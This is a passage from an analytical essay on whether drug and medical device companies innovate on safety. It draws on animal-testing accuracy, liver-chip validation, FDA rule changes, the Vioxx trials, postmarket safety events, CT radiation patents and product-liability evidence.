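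But project teams do not always have the same incentives as their company. AstraZeneca judged its research teams partly by how many compounds they had in testing, so the teams kept weak ones going. In its 2005–10 projects, 59% of drugs passed Phase I, compared with 48% for the industry, but only 15% passed Phase II, compared with 29%. Teams were also supposed to have back-up molecules in case the first one failed, but many of these were only slight variations on the original. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) describes one project with seven back-ups, all of which failed before human trials because of the same toxic effect.

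In 2011, AstraZeneca changed its safety testing and how it chose diseases, patients and doses. The proportion of its candidates that completed Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–10 to 19% in 2012–16, but because it made these changes together, we can't tell how much of the rise came from better toxicology. No new testing rule prompted the changes, which followed years of expensive failures. Those failures also show that regulators can't simply rely on companies' wish to save money, since AstraZeneca had that wish all along and still paid to develop seven versions of one toxic molecule.

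## Can required tests hold back better ones?

A required test can hold back a better one, and animal testing of drugs is probably the clearest case. But the legal requirement seems to have been only part of the obstacle. Congress removed it in December 2022, and few companies changed their testing right away, because they still didn't know whether regulators would trust other methods.

### Why companies stay with the old test

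FDA reviewers can compare a new drug's animal results with decades of earlier ones. For a new method, they have far fewer past results to compare, so they may ask for the animal study anyway. Other steps in drug development also depend on animal tests. Companies usually calculate the first human dose from animal data, with a default safety factor of ten (Liu and Fan, 2026, *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*). A test on cells in a dish doesn't yield that dose directly.

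A rough calculation shows how strongly this can favour the old test. A company developing a monoclonal antibody, a drug made of identical copies of one immune protein, typically uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, according to FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026). That comes to $7.2 million. Suppose a new method could replace all of them at no cost, but with a 10% chance that the FDA would reject the results and the drug would reach the market six months late. If the drug would earn $500 million a year until its patent expired, the expected loss would be $25 million, more than three times the saving. The company would do better to keep using primates even if it thought the new method was more accurate. (This leaves out any time that the new method saves, and long primate studies can delay a drug too.)

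If the company ran both tests, it would pay twice, and a bad result from the new test could delay a drug that had passed the old one. Rivals could also use the new method for free once it was proven, as with the newer heart and kidney tests. Technology Networks' *Passage of the FDA Modernization Act Enables New Era for Preclinical Testing* reports that many companies held back from investing in new methods before 2022 because they weren't confident that regulators would accept the data.

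### How well do animals predict harm to people?

Companies' slowness to replace animal tests would matter little if the tests were very accurate. The best-known study of their accuracy is a survey of 12 drug companies by Olson and colleagues (2000), which covered 150 compounds and 221 cases of harm in people. *Animal to human translation*, a review of such studies, reports that animal tests had shown a matching effect in 71% of the cases. Tests on rodents alone had predicted 43%, and tests on other species alone 63%.

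Olson and colleagues started from harms already seen in people, so these figures don't show how often animal tests give false alarms. A consortium of drug companies later measured both missed harms and false alarms in 182 drugs. Animal tests had found 48% of the harms that people suffered, and had found no harm in 84% of the comparisons where people suffered none (*Six decades of evidence*). People were harmed in 43% of the comparisons where animals were harmed, and unharmed in 86% of those where animals were unharmed.

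These four figures are consistent only if people were harmed in about 20 of every 100 comparisons. In that case, animal tests gave a warning in about 10 of those 20 and a false alarm in about 13 of the other 80. People would have been unharmed in 80% of the comparisons anyway, so a clean animal result only lowers the risk of harm from 20% to 14%. Liu and Fan, however, take the 86% to mean that a clean result strongly predicts safety in people.

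Liu and Fan, who work at Johnson & Johnson, analysed records for 7,565 drugs to find out which harms in people animal studies predict. For all 127 drugs that perforated the stomach or gut in dogs, the records showed the same harm in people. Other harms barely appear in animal studies. Psychiatric disorders, for example, make up less than 1% of recorded animal findings but 5% of human findings for conventional drugs, presumably because animals can't report how they feel.

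Any overall percentage is rough, because it depends on which drugs are included and what counts as a match. For harm to the heart and circulation, Olson and colleagues found that animal tests predicted more than 80% of cases, but the figure was below 30% in a study of 142 drugs approved in Japan. These studies also leave out drugs that companies dropped after bad results in animals. Some of those drugs would have injured people, so animal tests probably prevent more harm than the figures suggest, though others might have been good medicines.

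Animal tests can also fail to reveal dangerous reactions. In 2006, six healthy volunteers took TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at up to 500 times the planned human dose. All six had a severe immune reaction within minutes, because the antibody's target works differently in people. Researchers responded by developing tests on human blood and immune cells. The FDA says these tests predict such reactions, but the title of a 2015 paper it cites in the same passage says the whole-blood versions are poor at predicting the reaction to TGN1412.

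### A liver on a chip

Animal tests are particularly unreliable at predicting liver damage. *Human Tissue in the Evaluation of Safety and Efficacy of New Medicines* describes a comparison of more than 800 drugs known to harm human livers. Only 60% of them had a similar effect in rodents.

Emulate, a company in Boston, sells a possible alternative. Its liver chip is a piece of clear, flexible polymer with two tiny channels separated by a porous membrane. Human liver cells grow in one channel, and the other holds immune cells, cells that line the liver's blood vessels, and a third supporting type. Fluid carries the drug past the cells.

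Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, tested 27 drugs on 870 Liver-Chips. They classed 22 as toxic to the liver and five as non-toxic. The staff dosing the chips didn't know which was which. Over eight days, the researchers checked whether the liver cells made less albumin (a blood protein), released more of the enzyme ALT, or looked damaged. They counted a drug as toxic if any of these happened at a concentration below a chosen multiple of the drug's highest level in patients' blood.

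People usually quote the chip's sensitivity of 87% (the share of toxic drugs it detected) and specificity of 100% (the share of non-toxic drugs it cleared). Those figures come from the 18 drugs tested on cells from two donors. The table compares them with other results from the same study, including one for spheroids, the small balls of liver cells that many companies already use.

| Method | Toxic drugs detected | Non-toxic drugs cleared |
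|---|---|---|
| Chip, two donors | 13 of 15 (87%) | 3 of 3 |
| Chip, two donors, with an earlier published cut-off | 12 of 15 (80%) | 3 of 3 |
| Chip, one donor | 17 of 22 (77%) | 5 of 5 |
| Spheroids | 9 of 19 (47%) | 3 of 3 |

The sensitivity is impressive, because companies had judged from animal tests that every one of the toxic drugs was safe enough to give to people. The specificity is much less certain. A chip that wrongly flagged one harmless drug in five as toxic would still clear all three harmless drugs about half the time. The researchers also used the same drugs to choose the cut-off that produced the 87% figure, picking it to detect as many toxic drugs as possible without any false alarms.

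Ewart and colleagues write that a toxic result on the chip means a roughly 87% probability of harm in people, but 87% is the share of toxic drugs that the chip detects, not the chance that a flagged drug is toxic. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate drugs are toxic, and that the chip detects 87% of them but also wrongly flags one in five of the harmless ones. It would flag about 17 toxic drugs and 16 harmless ones, so a flagged drug would be toxic only about half the time. Researchers would need to test many more harmless drugs to know how many good medicines the chip would reject.

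The team included Emulate employees, who had an interest in a good result, as well as researchers from Janssen, AbbVie and Harvard, and Jack Scannell, who named Eroom's law. But the drug-company consortium had set the performance criteria and recommended many of the drugs, and two outside toxicologists verified the data. Such a study would also be hard to get without the maker, which can recover the cost from every company that buys its chips.

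The study doesn't show that the chip could replace animal tests, because it didn't test whether the chip detects the toxic drugs that animal tests already catch. Ewart and colleagues propose using the chip before the animal studies, when a company is choosing among three to five molecules. They estimate that this would be worth $3 billion a year to the industry, yet they acknowledge that few companies use organ chips routinely. Companies were always free to run extra tests first, so the animal requirement can't explain the low use. Either companies doubted the chip or the estimate is too high.

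### Slow changes to the rules

The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which Congress passed in December 2022, removed a long-standing legal requirement to test new drugs on animals before people (Fierce Biotech). Companies could now submit "nonclinical" tests, which include cell tests, organ chips and computer models as well as animal studies. But the FDA's own regulations, which companies and reviewers work from, still referred to animals. The Center for a Humane Economy (2023), an animal-welfare group, pointed out the conflict in a letter almost a year after the law passed.

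In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception. The plan started with monoclonal antibodies and proposed a pilot programme in which selected developers would use mainly non-animal methods. That October, the agency let a cancer drug enter human trials on non-animal data alone for the first time, according to NAVS (2026), a group that campaigns against animal experiments. In December the FDA issued guidance that reduces or removes six-month primate studies for antibodies.

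The FDA finally moved to replace "animal" with "nonclinical" in its regulations on September 21, 2026. The public can comment until December 7, and the agency will withdraw the rule if it receives significant objections. Otherwise the rule could take effect as early as February 4, 2027, according to Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026). A further bill, the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, would require the agency to make the change within a year. The Senate and the House have each passed a version, but by late September they had not agreed on a single text. The new wording doesn't change the standard of evidence or forbid animal studies, as the FDA (2026) stressed when it announced the rule.

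### What companies did after 2022

There is little sign that companies moved to new methods soon after Congress removed the legal requirement, which suggests that the requirement wasn't the main obstacle. In a survey of 350 people at drug companies, regulators and contract laboratories, published in July 2024, 77% said they weren't using cell-based alternatives to animals (NovaMedica (2024)). This can't mean that 77% of companies did no cell tests, since all of them have to test for hERG. More importantly, 60% still cited worries about regulation as a reason for not using alternatives, a year and a half after the law had changed.

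European and British regulators could already consider applications without animal data for several years before the American law changed, but few companies had tried it, according to Lonza, a contract manufacturer. American companies had also been sending the FDA results from non-animal methods, usually computer models or cell tests, long before 2022. So the old law didn't keep such evidence out, and changing it didn't make companies confident enough to rely on that evidence alone.

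Activity on new methods has increased since the FDA began to explain what it would accept. Its programme for qualifying them accepted eight submissions during its pilot phase, became permanent in July 2025, and had more than 16 submissions under way by early 2026. This suggests that a clear route to acceptance matters more than permission, although the methods were also improving. When the FDA published draft guidance on new methods in March 2026, industry groups supported it but still asked for clearer instructions on how to validate a method (RAPS).

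### Dropping an old test too early

The FDA seems divided on animal tests. When it released its draft guidance, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development*, its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that animal testing "has a poor track record of predicting safety and efficacy in humans" (FDA). But the official notice for the guidance calls animal studies "a critical method to identify potential risks to human health". Animal tests catch about half of the harms, so both descriptions are defensible.

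If a regulator dropped the required test, the replacement would need to catch at least as many dangerous drugs, or more volunteers and patients would be injured. No single chip can do this. Liver damage causes only 13% of the safety failures in human trials, so even a perfect liver chip would miss most of the dangers. Liver cells also could not have revealed what thalidomide does to an embryo. Developers are working on chips for the kidney and for tissue from pregnancy, but each will need its own evidence that it works.

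Rise for Animals calls this a double standard, because animal tests never had to pass the validation that new methods now face. That is historically true, but it is a better reason to evaluate the animal tests than to trust new methods sooner. While nobody knows which test is better, the safest course is to run both and compare the results, which the FDA encourages. Companies would be more willing to run both if the agency promised not to delay a drug just because an experimental test gave an odd result.

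Formal qualification, a process regulators created, is a more lasting solution. A developer asks the FDA to accept a method for one stated purpose and shows that it works reliably and reflects human biology. If the agency agrees, companies can use the method for that purpose without justifying it again for every drug. In the earlier calculation, replacing the primates is worthwhile if the chance of rejection is below about 3%, and qualification could plausibly bring it that low.

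Qualification is slow, however, as the kidney markers showed. The FDA reported in April 2026 that a liver system had reached the final stages, but Emulate was still waiting in October, almost four years after its study appeared, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

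## Do drug companies compete on safety?

Drug companies compete on safety when doctors already know that existing drugs cause a particular harm and a company can prove that its drug causes less of it. They have much less reason to look for a harm that nobody has noticed, and some reason to keep quiet if they find one. The painkiller Vioxx illustrates both. Its maker, Merck, ran a large trial to prove that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older painkiller, and the results included an early sign that Vioxx caused heart attacks.

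### Selling a safer drug

Fexofenadine (Allegra) is one drug that sold on safety. The body makes it from terfenadine, the antihistamine that could disturb the heartbeat, but it relieves hay fever without that danger. Terfenadine's manufacturer introduced fexofenadine in 1996. A few months later the FDA moved to take terfenadine off the market, because patients now had a safer alternative.

The manufacturer was replacing its own drug, so this wasn't simply a safer company beating a more dangerous one. But rivals already sold antihistamines without the problem, such as loratadine (Claritin), and the manufacturer would presumably have lost customers to them without a replacement.

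A drug's label, the prescribing information that the FDA approves along with the drug, largely determines what a company can say about its safety. In the United States, a company can't legally advertise a prescription drug as safer than a competitor's without substantial evidence, usually from trials that compare the two. Approval doesn't require such a comparison, so a company that wants to market its drug as safer often has to pay for another large trial. If that trial shows the drug is safer, the company can credibly tell doctors so.

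### A painkiller that was easier on the stomach

Naproxen, ibuprofen and similar painkillers can cause ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cites an estimate that these harms put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital each year and kill 16,500. These painkillers block two enzymes. COX-2 produces substances that cause pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps maintain the stomach lining and form blood clots. A drug that blocked only COX-2 should therefore relieve pain without damaging the stomach.

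Two such drugs, celecoxib (Celebrex) and then Merck's rofecoxib (Vioxx), reached the American market within months of each other. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. They relieved pain no better than the older drugs, so the companies were selling them on safety. Kirchner, in *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, pointed out that the new drugs cost substantially more, which left open whether less stomach bleeding was worth the price.

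Merck tested its claim in the VIGOR trial (Bombardier et al.), which randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The dose of Vioxx was twice the maximum approved for long-term use, which made the trial a demanding test of the drug's effect on the stomach.

| Patients who had | Vioxx | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| An ulcer, bleed or other confirmed stomach or upper-gut problem | 1.4% | 3.0% |
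| A serious one (perforation, obstruction or severe bleeding) | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| A heart attack | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Death from any cause | 0.5% | 0.4% |

For every 1,000 patients, Vioxx prevented about five serious stomach or gut problems and about eleven milder ones, mostly ulcers, but came with about three more heart attacks. A patient might reasonably think this a bad trade, especially at a higher price.

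The article didn't present the results as a trade-off between stomach and heart risks. It gave the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but reversed the comparison for heart attacks. These were four or five times as common on Vioxx, but the article described them as less common on naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2. The researchers attributed the difference to naproxen, which they thought had protected the heart as aspirin does (*Reporting bias in medical research*).

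That explanation was possible. Naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference, far more than aspirin does. But the trial had so few heart attacks that the true figure could have been anywhere from 30% to 90%, and the low end is similar to aspirin's effect. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether naproxen prevented heart attacks or Vioxx caused them.

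Merck and its advisers had foreseen that the two drugs might affect the heart differently, because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot and Vioxx doesn't. Independent committees reviewed each possible heart problem during the trial, but for a later analysis that would pool several studies. The plan for VIGOR carefully defined a test for the harm that Merck wanted to advertise Vioxx as causing less often, but it included no separate analysis of heart problems.

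### Four more years on the market

Merck submitted the VIGOR trial of Vioxx to the FDA in June 2000, but the drug's label carried no warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. The revised label also described the drug's advantage for the stomach. While the label still lacked the warning, Merck kept advertising Vioxx directly to the public in a campaign that Kravitz (2006) calls "vigorous and highly successful" in *Author's Reply*.

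A trial with a different purpose settled the question. Merck hoped to sell Vioxx to prevent colon polyps, and tested it against a placebo in a trial called APPROVe (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005, *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*). Patients on Vioxx had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 on placebo (*Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*). A placebo can't protect the heart, so Vioxx must have caused the extra events. The difference became clear only after 18 months of treatment, twice as long as the typical patient spent in VIGOR.

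Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, after doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million people. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits. Estimates of the harm vary widely. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, cites an estimate of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives figures of about 100,000 heart attacks and about 10,000 deaths.

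Celecoxib had a similar problem, at least at high doses. In its own polyp trial, 7 of 679 patients on placebo had a serious heart problem or stroke, compared with 16 of 685 who took 200 mg twice a day (NEJM Clinician). An analysis of six placebo-controlled trials found little sign of extra risk at 400 mg once a day, but about three times the risk at 400 mg twice a day. The two companies had competed to protect the stomach, but neither had established that its drug was safe for the heart before millions of people took it.

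Competition may even have made it harder to notice the danger. The clearest way to prove that Vioxx had an advantage over naproxen was to compare the two drugs, but only a comparison with a placebo could show whether Vioxx itself was dangerous. Companies also kept many vulnerable people out of the Vioxx trials. Patients who took medicines for heart disease or related conditions had little opportunity to take part, yet they made up 68.8% of older patients who took arthritis medicines in Western Australia in 2000, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*.

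Ordinary medical records might have helped identify the risk of Vioxx. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British records from 1999 to 2004. It compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their use some months earlier, and found a fourfold risk in the data from the first two years of sales. This method probably exaggerates the risk of a new drug, because as its use spreads, patients are more likely to be taking it in the later period anyway. A second method compared patients at the same date and found a 46% higher risk, but it needed three years of data. Merck already had the VIGOR results by then, so the records would only have confirmed an existing suspicion.

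### What bad news costs a company

Investors and doctors punish drug companies for safety scandals, which gives the companies a strong incentive to avoid them, though rivals don't seem to gain much when a company is punished.

Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, studied share prices after news of dangerous drugs. Just before the 1962 law, such news lowered the share prices of the drug's maker and of the whole industry. It didn't affect the sales of other drugs, or the shares of European companies that did little business in America. Dranove and Olsen concluded that investors expected Congress to make testing more expensive, and weren't worried that patients would lose faith in medicines. In the 1970s and 1980s, when strict testing was already law, only the shares of the company recalling the drug fell.

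The penalty can be large. *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health* (Kim 2023) cites an estimate that product recalls reduce a company's market value by an average of $256 million in the three weeks or so around the announcement. A boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, is less drastic. Advertisements for the drug must display the warning prominently, and the company can't use "reminder" advertisements for it, according to *Out of the Black Box* (Magnuson 2008), an article for drug marketers. The FDA required boxed warnings on 91 products in 2004 and 2005, more than twice as many as in the 25 years to 2000.

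If companies competed strongly on safety, we would expect rivals to rush to offer a safer drug after a warning. Krieger, Li and Thakor (2021), in *Find and Replace*, looked for this response after FDA Public Health Advisories, which announce newly discovered risks of drugs already on sale. They compared companies that had received an advisory with drug companies that hadn't, over three-year periods. The affected companies increased research spending by 21% relative to their assets. They mostly did so by buying drugs that others were already developing for the same diseases, and didn't start significantly more projects of their own.

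Companies that were developing drugs for the same diseases, but had none on sale, started fewer projects in that area and shut down more of their existing ones. Krieger and colleagues take this as evidence that competitors don't rush to replace the affected drug. They argue that an advisory makes doctors wary of new drugs of the same kind, which lowers expected profits for every company. In their view, the affected company stays because it has already invested in factories, sales staff and relationships with doctors in that area. This fits terfenadine, whose own maker supplied the replacement. The study doesn't show whether the replacement drugs were safer, though some of the ones that companies bought may have been.

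Rivals that already have a competing drug on sale may react differently. *The ‘Black Box’ of Strategy* (2016) found that companies change their sales visits to doctors when a rival's drug gets a boxed warning. But another study, which Reason quotes in *When the FDA Freaks Out About a Drug*, found no change in the promotion of substitutes after an FDA advisory. Any extra sales visits would only promote drugs that the rivals already have.

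### Reasons to delay or hide bad results

Because bad news is so expensive, companies have an incentive both to prevent harm and to hide it. The painkiller celecoxib is a well-documented case of hiding. A trial funded by Pharmacia, then its maker, compared its effects on the stomach with those of older painkillers. The published article reported that celecoxib caused fewer ulcers over six months of treatment. The researchers already had results for the full twelve months, but they left them out. Those results showed that celecoxib didn't have the advantage the company was selling.

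Merck did something similar with Vioxx. The published article on its ADVANTAGE trial, which compared Vioxx with naproxen, omitted the deaths of some participants. Jeffrey Lisse, the article's first author, later said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft. "I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me," he said. Merck's spokesman wrote in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006) that any suggestion that the company acted improperly in developing or marketing the drug was "simply false".

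Both omissions concerned safety claims that the companies were competing on. When a safety result can win customers, a company has a reason to run the trial, but also to publish only the favourable part of the results. Regulators can limit this because they see data that companies don't publish in journals. A later analysis of VIGOR, for example, used such data from FDA reports to show a significant increase in serious cardiovascular events.

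Kim tested whether pressure from investors makes companies slower to recall drugs. He classed a company as short-termist if, for example, it often beat analysts' profit forecasts by two cents a share or less, a sign that managers may be adjusting results to meet the forecasts. Depending on the measure, such companies were 48% to 77.5% less likely to recall a drug at any given time than other companies that made the same drug. Patients and doctors also reported 10% to 48% more adverse events for these companies' products.

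These results don't necessarily mean that the companies hid side effects. When several companies make the same drug, they share its side effects, so differences in recalls probably come mostly from faulty batches and labels. A report of an adverse event also doesn't prove that the drug caused it. Still, the delay was apparently bad for shareholders too. In the 60 days after a recall, shares in the slowest fifth of companies did 13 percentage points worse than shares in the fastest fifth. So managers who focus on the next quarter can harm both patients and their own company.

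### The race to approval

Every month a company waits for approval costs it a month of sales under patent, so it has a reason to run the shortest trials the FDA will accept. Most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge, a medical news site. A trial that short couldn't have revealed the difference that emerged in APPROVe after 18 months.

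*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) found that 32% of new drugs had a safety event after approval. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years. Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were official safety communications, and only three were withdrawals.

These figures help explain why companies don't volunteer for longer trials. If a drug would earn $500 million a year until its patent expired, another 18 months of testing before launch would cost the company $750 million in sales. Three withdrawals among 222 drugs is a rate of about 1.4%. Even if a withdrawal cost $10 billion, and the longer trial would always prevent it, the trial would save the company only about $135 million on average. (This ignores the cost of boxed warnings, which are much more common but less damaging.) The company would do better to launch the drug and study it afterwards,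 or not study it at all. The longer trial might well be better for society, because the company's calculation leaves out most of the harm that unsafe drugs do to patients. But the calculation also leaves out the harm to patients who would have to wait for a good drug.

The FDA is also under time pressure. Since 1992 companies have paid it fees to review their applications, and in return it has committed to deadlines. Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. Reviewers may have rushed, but drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, so a quick review isn't dangerous in itself. Reviewers may instead approve clearly safe drugs early and spend all the time they have on the doubtful ones. If so, both results would reflect which drugs are difficult to judge, and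 moving the deadline wouldn't make the drugs safer.

The rate was also 2.2 times as high for drugs with accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence of benefit. This shows that when the regulator accepts less evidence before approval, more safety problems tend to emerge afterwards. That may still be a sensible risk for patients with no other treatment.

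### A safer pill and more heroin deaths

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that releases its dose slowly. People who misused it often crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, innovated on safety by introducing a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, which immediately replaced the old one (Penn LDI's *Opioid Epidemic*).

The new pill was also good for business. In 2013 the FDA let Purdue describe the pill's resistance to abuse on the label, and refused to approve copies of the old version. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* argues that presenting such pills as innovations suited companies that wanted to keep competitors off the market. Purdue thus had a claim on the label and protection from copies, the two rewards that usually make a safety feature profitable.

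*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) studied what happened next by comparing states with different rates of OxyContin misuse before 2010. Heroin deaths rose most in the states where misuse had been highest, and the rise began immediately after the change. An earlier version of the paper found less evidence that total opioid deaths fell in those states, possibly because people switched to other opioids, including more dangerous ones such as fentanyl.

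States with more OxyContin misuse may have differed in other ways, such as the local supply of heroin, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the whole increase to those differences. The new pill may also have stopped some people from becoming addicted, a benefit that would take years to show up in the number of deaths. But one company's safer product didn't reduce the overall danger to people who were already addicted.

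### When safety is part of the race

Drug companies compete mainly for approval, and after that for sales. Safety helps them compete for sales when a known harm puts doctors off the existing drugs. This was true of stomach bleeding, because doctors had long blamed it on painkillers and a trial of less than a year could show that a new drug caused less of it. Heart attacks, however, are so common among older people with arthritis that a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the new pill. Tegmark's claim that companies would compete on safety is therefore true of some harms, but companies are least likely to compete on unfamiliar harms, which are the ones a testing requirement most needs to catch.

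Regulation did improve the competition that took place. If Merck could have advertised Vioxx as safer for the stomach without evidence, it would have had little reason to run VIGOR, and the first sign of the heart attacks might have come years later. It ran APPROVe because it also needed trial evidence to market the drug for polyps. Merck wanted new selling points from both trials, and it found the danger because the rules required it to test those claims on thousands of people.

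## Do lawsuits, publicity and pollution rules produce safety inventions too?

Publicity and pollution rules have both produced safety inventions, and lawsuits probably have too. But the threat of lawsuits has also driven companies away from risky products. The inventions that followed one strict pollution rule made compliance cheaper but did not remove more pollution.

Evidence from other industries helps because most of the drug studies counted new drugs rather than safety inventions. Patent offices have separate categories for inventions that protect patients from radiation or remove sulphur from waste gases, so researchers can count them directly. Pollution differs from product safety, but it is much easier to measure than a rare side effect.

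### Radiation overdoses in the news

A CT scanner combines X-rays from many angles into a detailed image. A chest scan uses about 350 times as much radiation as an ordinary chest X-ray. In October 2009 the FDA warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose after changing a scanner's settings to show blood flow in the brain more clearly. The New York Times then ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years. The share of patients who believed that a CT scan could raise their risk of cancer rose from 3% in a 2002 survey to 25% by 2010.

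Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, studied how manufacturers responded by comparing eight categories of patent for reducing or controlling radiation with 132 other categories for the same kind of equipment. From 2010 to 2015, the safety categories averaged about 3.4 patents a year each, roughly 110% more than the 1.6 or so they would have had if they had kept pace with the others.

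This comparison would exaggerate the effect if companies had moved researchers from other scanner features to safety. The increase was smaller, at 56% to 87%, when Galasso and Luo compared the safety patents with patents for MRI and ultrasound or for medical implants. It was 36% when they also excluded every company with patents in both radiation safety and implants, a strict test that removes more than half of the safety patents. The size of the effect is uncertain, but some increase appears in every comparison.

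Some of the inventions were simple, such as warnings when a dose exceeds a set limit. The FDA had recommended such features, and the manufacturers' trade association wrote them into its standards. Others required a different way of producing the image. Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess at the image and corrects it repeatedly, which can reduce the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known of the method since the 1970s but shelved it because it took 45 minutes to produce one slice of an image, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even with modern computers it was slower, and by one estimate radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to the oddly smooth pictures. Manufacturers invested heavily in it only once hospitals cared about the dose.

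Hospitals' behaviour supports this explanation. Older Americans on Medicare had about 20% fewer high-radiation procedures than the trend in other imaging would predict, yet hospitals and clinics became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. They were paying for safer scanners even though they were using scanners less. We would expect this from Akerlof's argument about lemons, because scanners can display their doses and buyers can compare them.

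Rivals also responded. General Electric had made the scanners in the first accidents, but Siemens, which had no part in them, adopted iterative reconstruction in the same year. Krieger and colleagues found the opposite for drugs, where rivals tended to retreat after a safety warning. One likely reason for the difference is that news reports blamed the scanner accidents on operators, so buyers still trusted the technology.

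The manufacturers also faced pressure from Congress and the FDA. Congress held a hearing, although its bill to certify operators never became law, and the FDA began to take longer to review new scanners. But the agency concluded that the manufacturers had not broken its rules. Companies made safer scanners even though the existing ones had already satisfied the regulator.

### Devices released from stricter review

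The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A Class III device generally needs approval based on clinical evidence, which costs a company $75 million on average. A Class II device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the average cost is $24 million. For most Class I devices, the company only has to register.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved some types of medical device to a less strictly regulated class. Soft contact lenses, for example, went from Class III to Class II, and ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared the reclassified devices with similar ones that stayed in the same class and with devices the FDA moved later.

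| Change relative to other devices | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Part of a 140–337% rise in patents and new devices | Up 62%, but not clearly in the preferred comparison |
| Patients hospitalised | No consistent change, possibly a rise | Down 61–71% |
| Chance of at least one patent a year that stresses safety | Possibly up | Roughly doubled |

Companies invented more under lighter review, which is some evidence against the claim that strict review encourages invention. But we can't conclude that the stricter review did nothing for safety. Only 12 of the moves from Class III to Class II were suitable for the study, and the preferred comparison suggests that more patients went to hospital afterwards. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* described the injury results for these devices in an earlier version of the study as mixed and somewhat noisy.

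The fall in injuries after devices moved to Class I is more surprising. Rogers argues that companies had more to fear from lawsuits after the move. In the 1990s, companies could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had met the Class II requirements, but they lost this defence when their devices moved to Class I. Large companies, which have more to lose in court, improved safety more than small ones. In 2015 the FDA eased the rules for another group of devices, whose makers had already lost the defence, and Rogers found no improvement in safety. If extra competition or less paperwork had caused the earlier improvement, safety should have improved in 2015 too.

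The patent evidence is weaker than the injury evidence. Rogers recorded whether a type of device had at least one patent stressing safety in a given year, and more patents of any kind would make that more likely. A 62% rise in patents could explain up to about 60% of the doubling, even if inventors were no more interested in safety than before. However, the result holds under other ways of identifying safety patents.

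The FDA also chose these devices because they seemed relatively safe, so the results don't show what would happen if it relaxed the rules for a new or dangerous one. Rogers found that, on average, the proportion of reported problems that were serious fell only if the technology was more than about 30 years old when it left Class III, or about 63 years old when it left Class II. Companies may not yet know what can go wrong with a newer device, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives them little guidance on what to fix.

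### When suppliers would rather leave

Lawsuits can also stop companies from inventing. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The FDA approved its implant in 1983, but surgeons later found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

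DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In a survey from the time, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which drew most of the lawsuits. Patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the shortage of materials, rather than a general loss of faith in implants, caused much of the decline. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from lawsuits if they had no part in designing or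 making an implant, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

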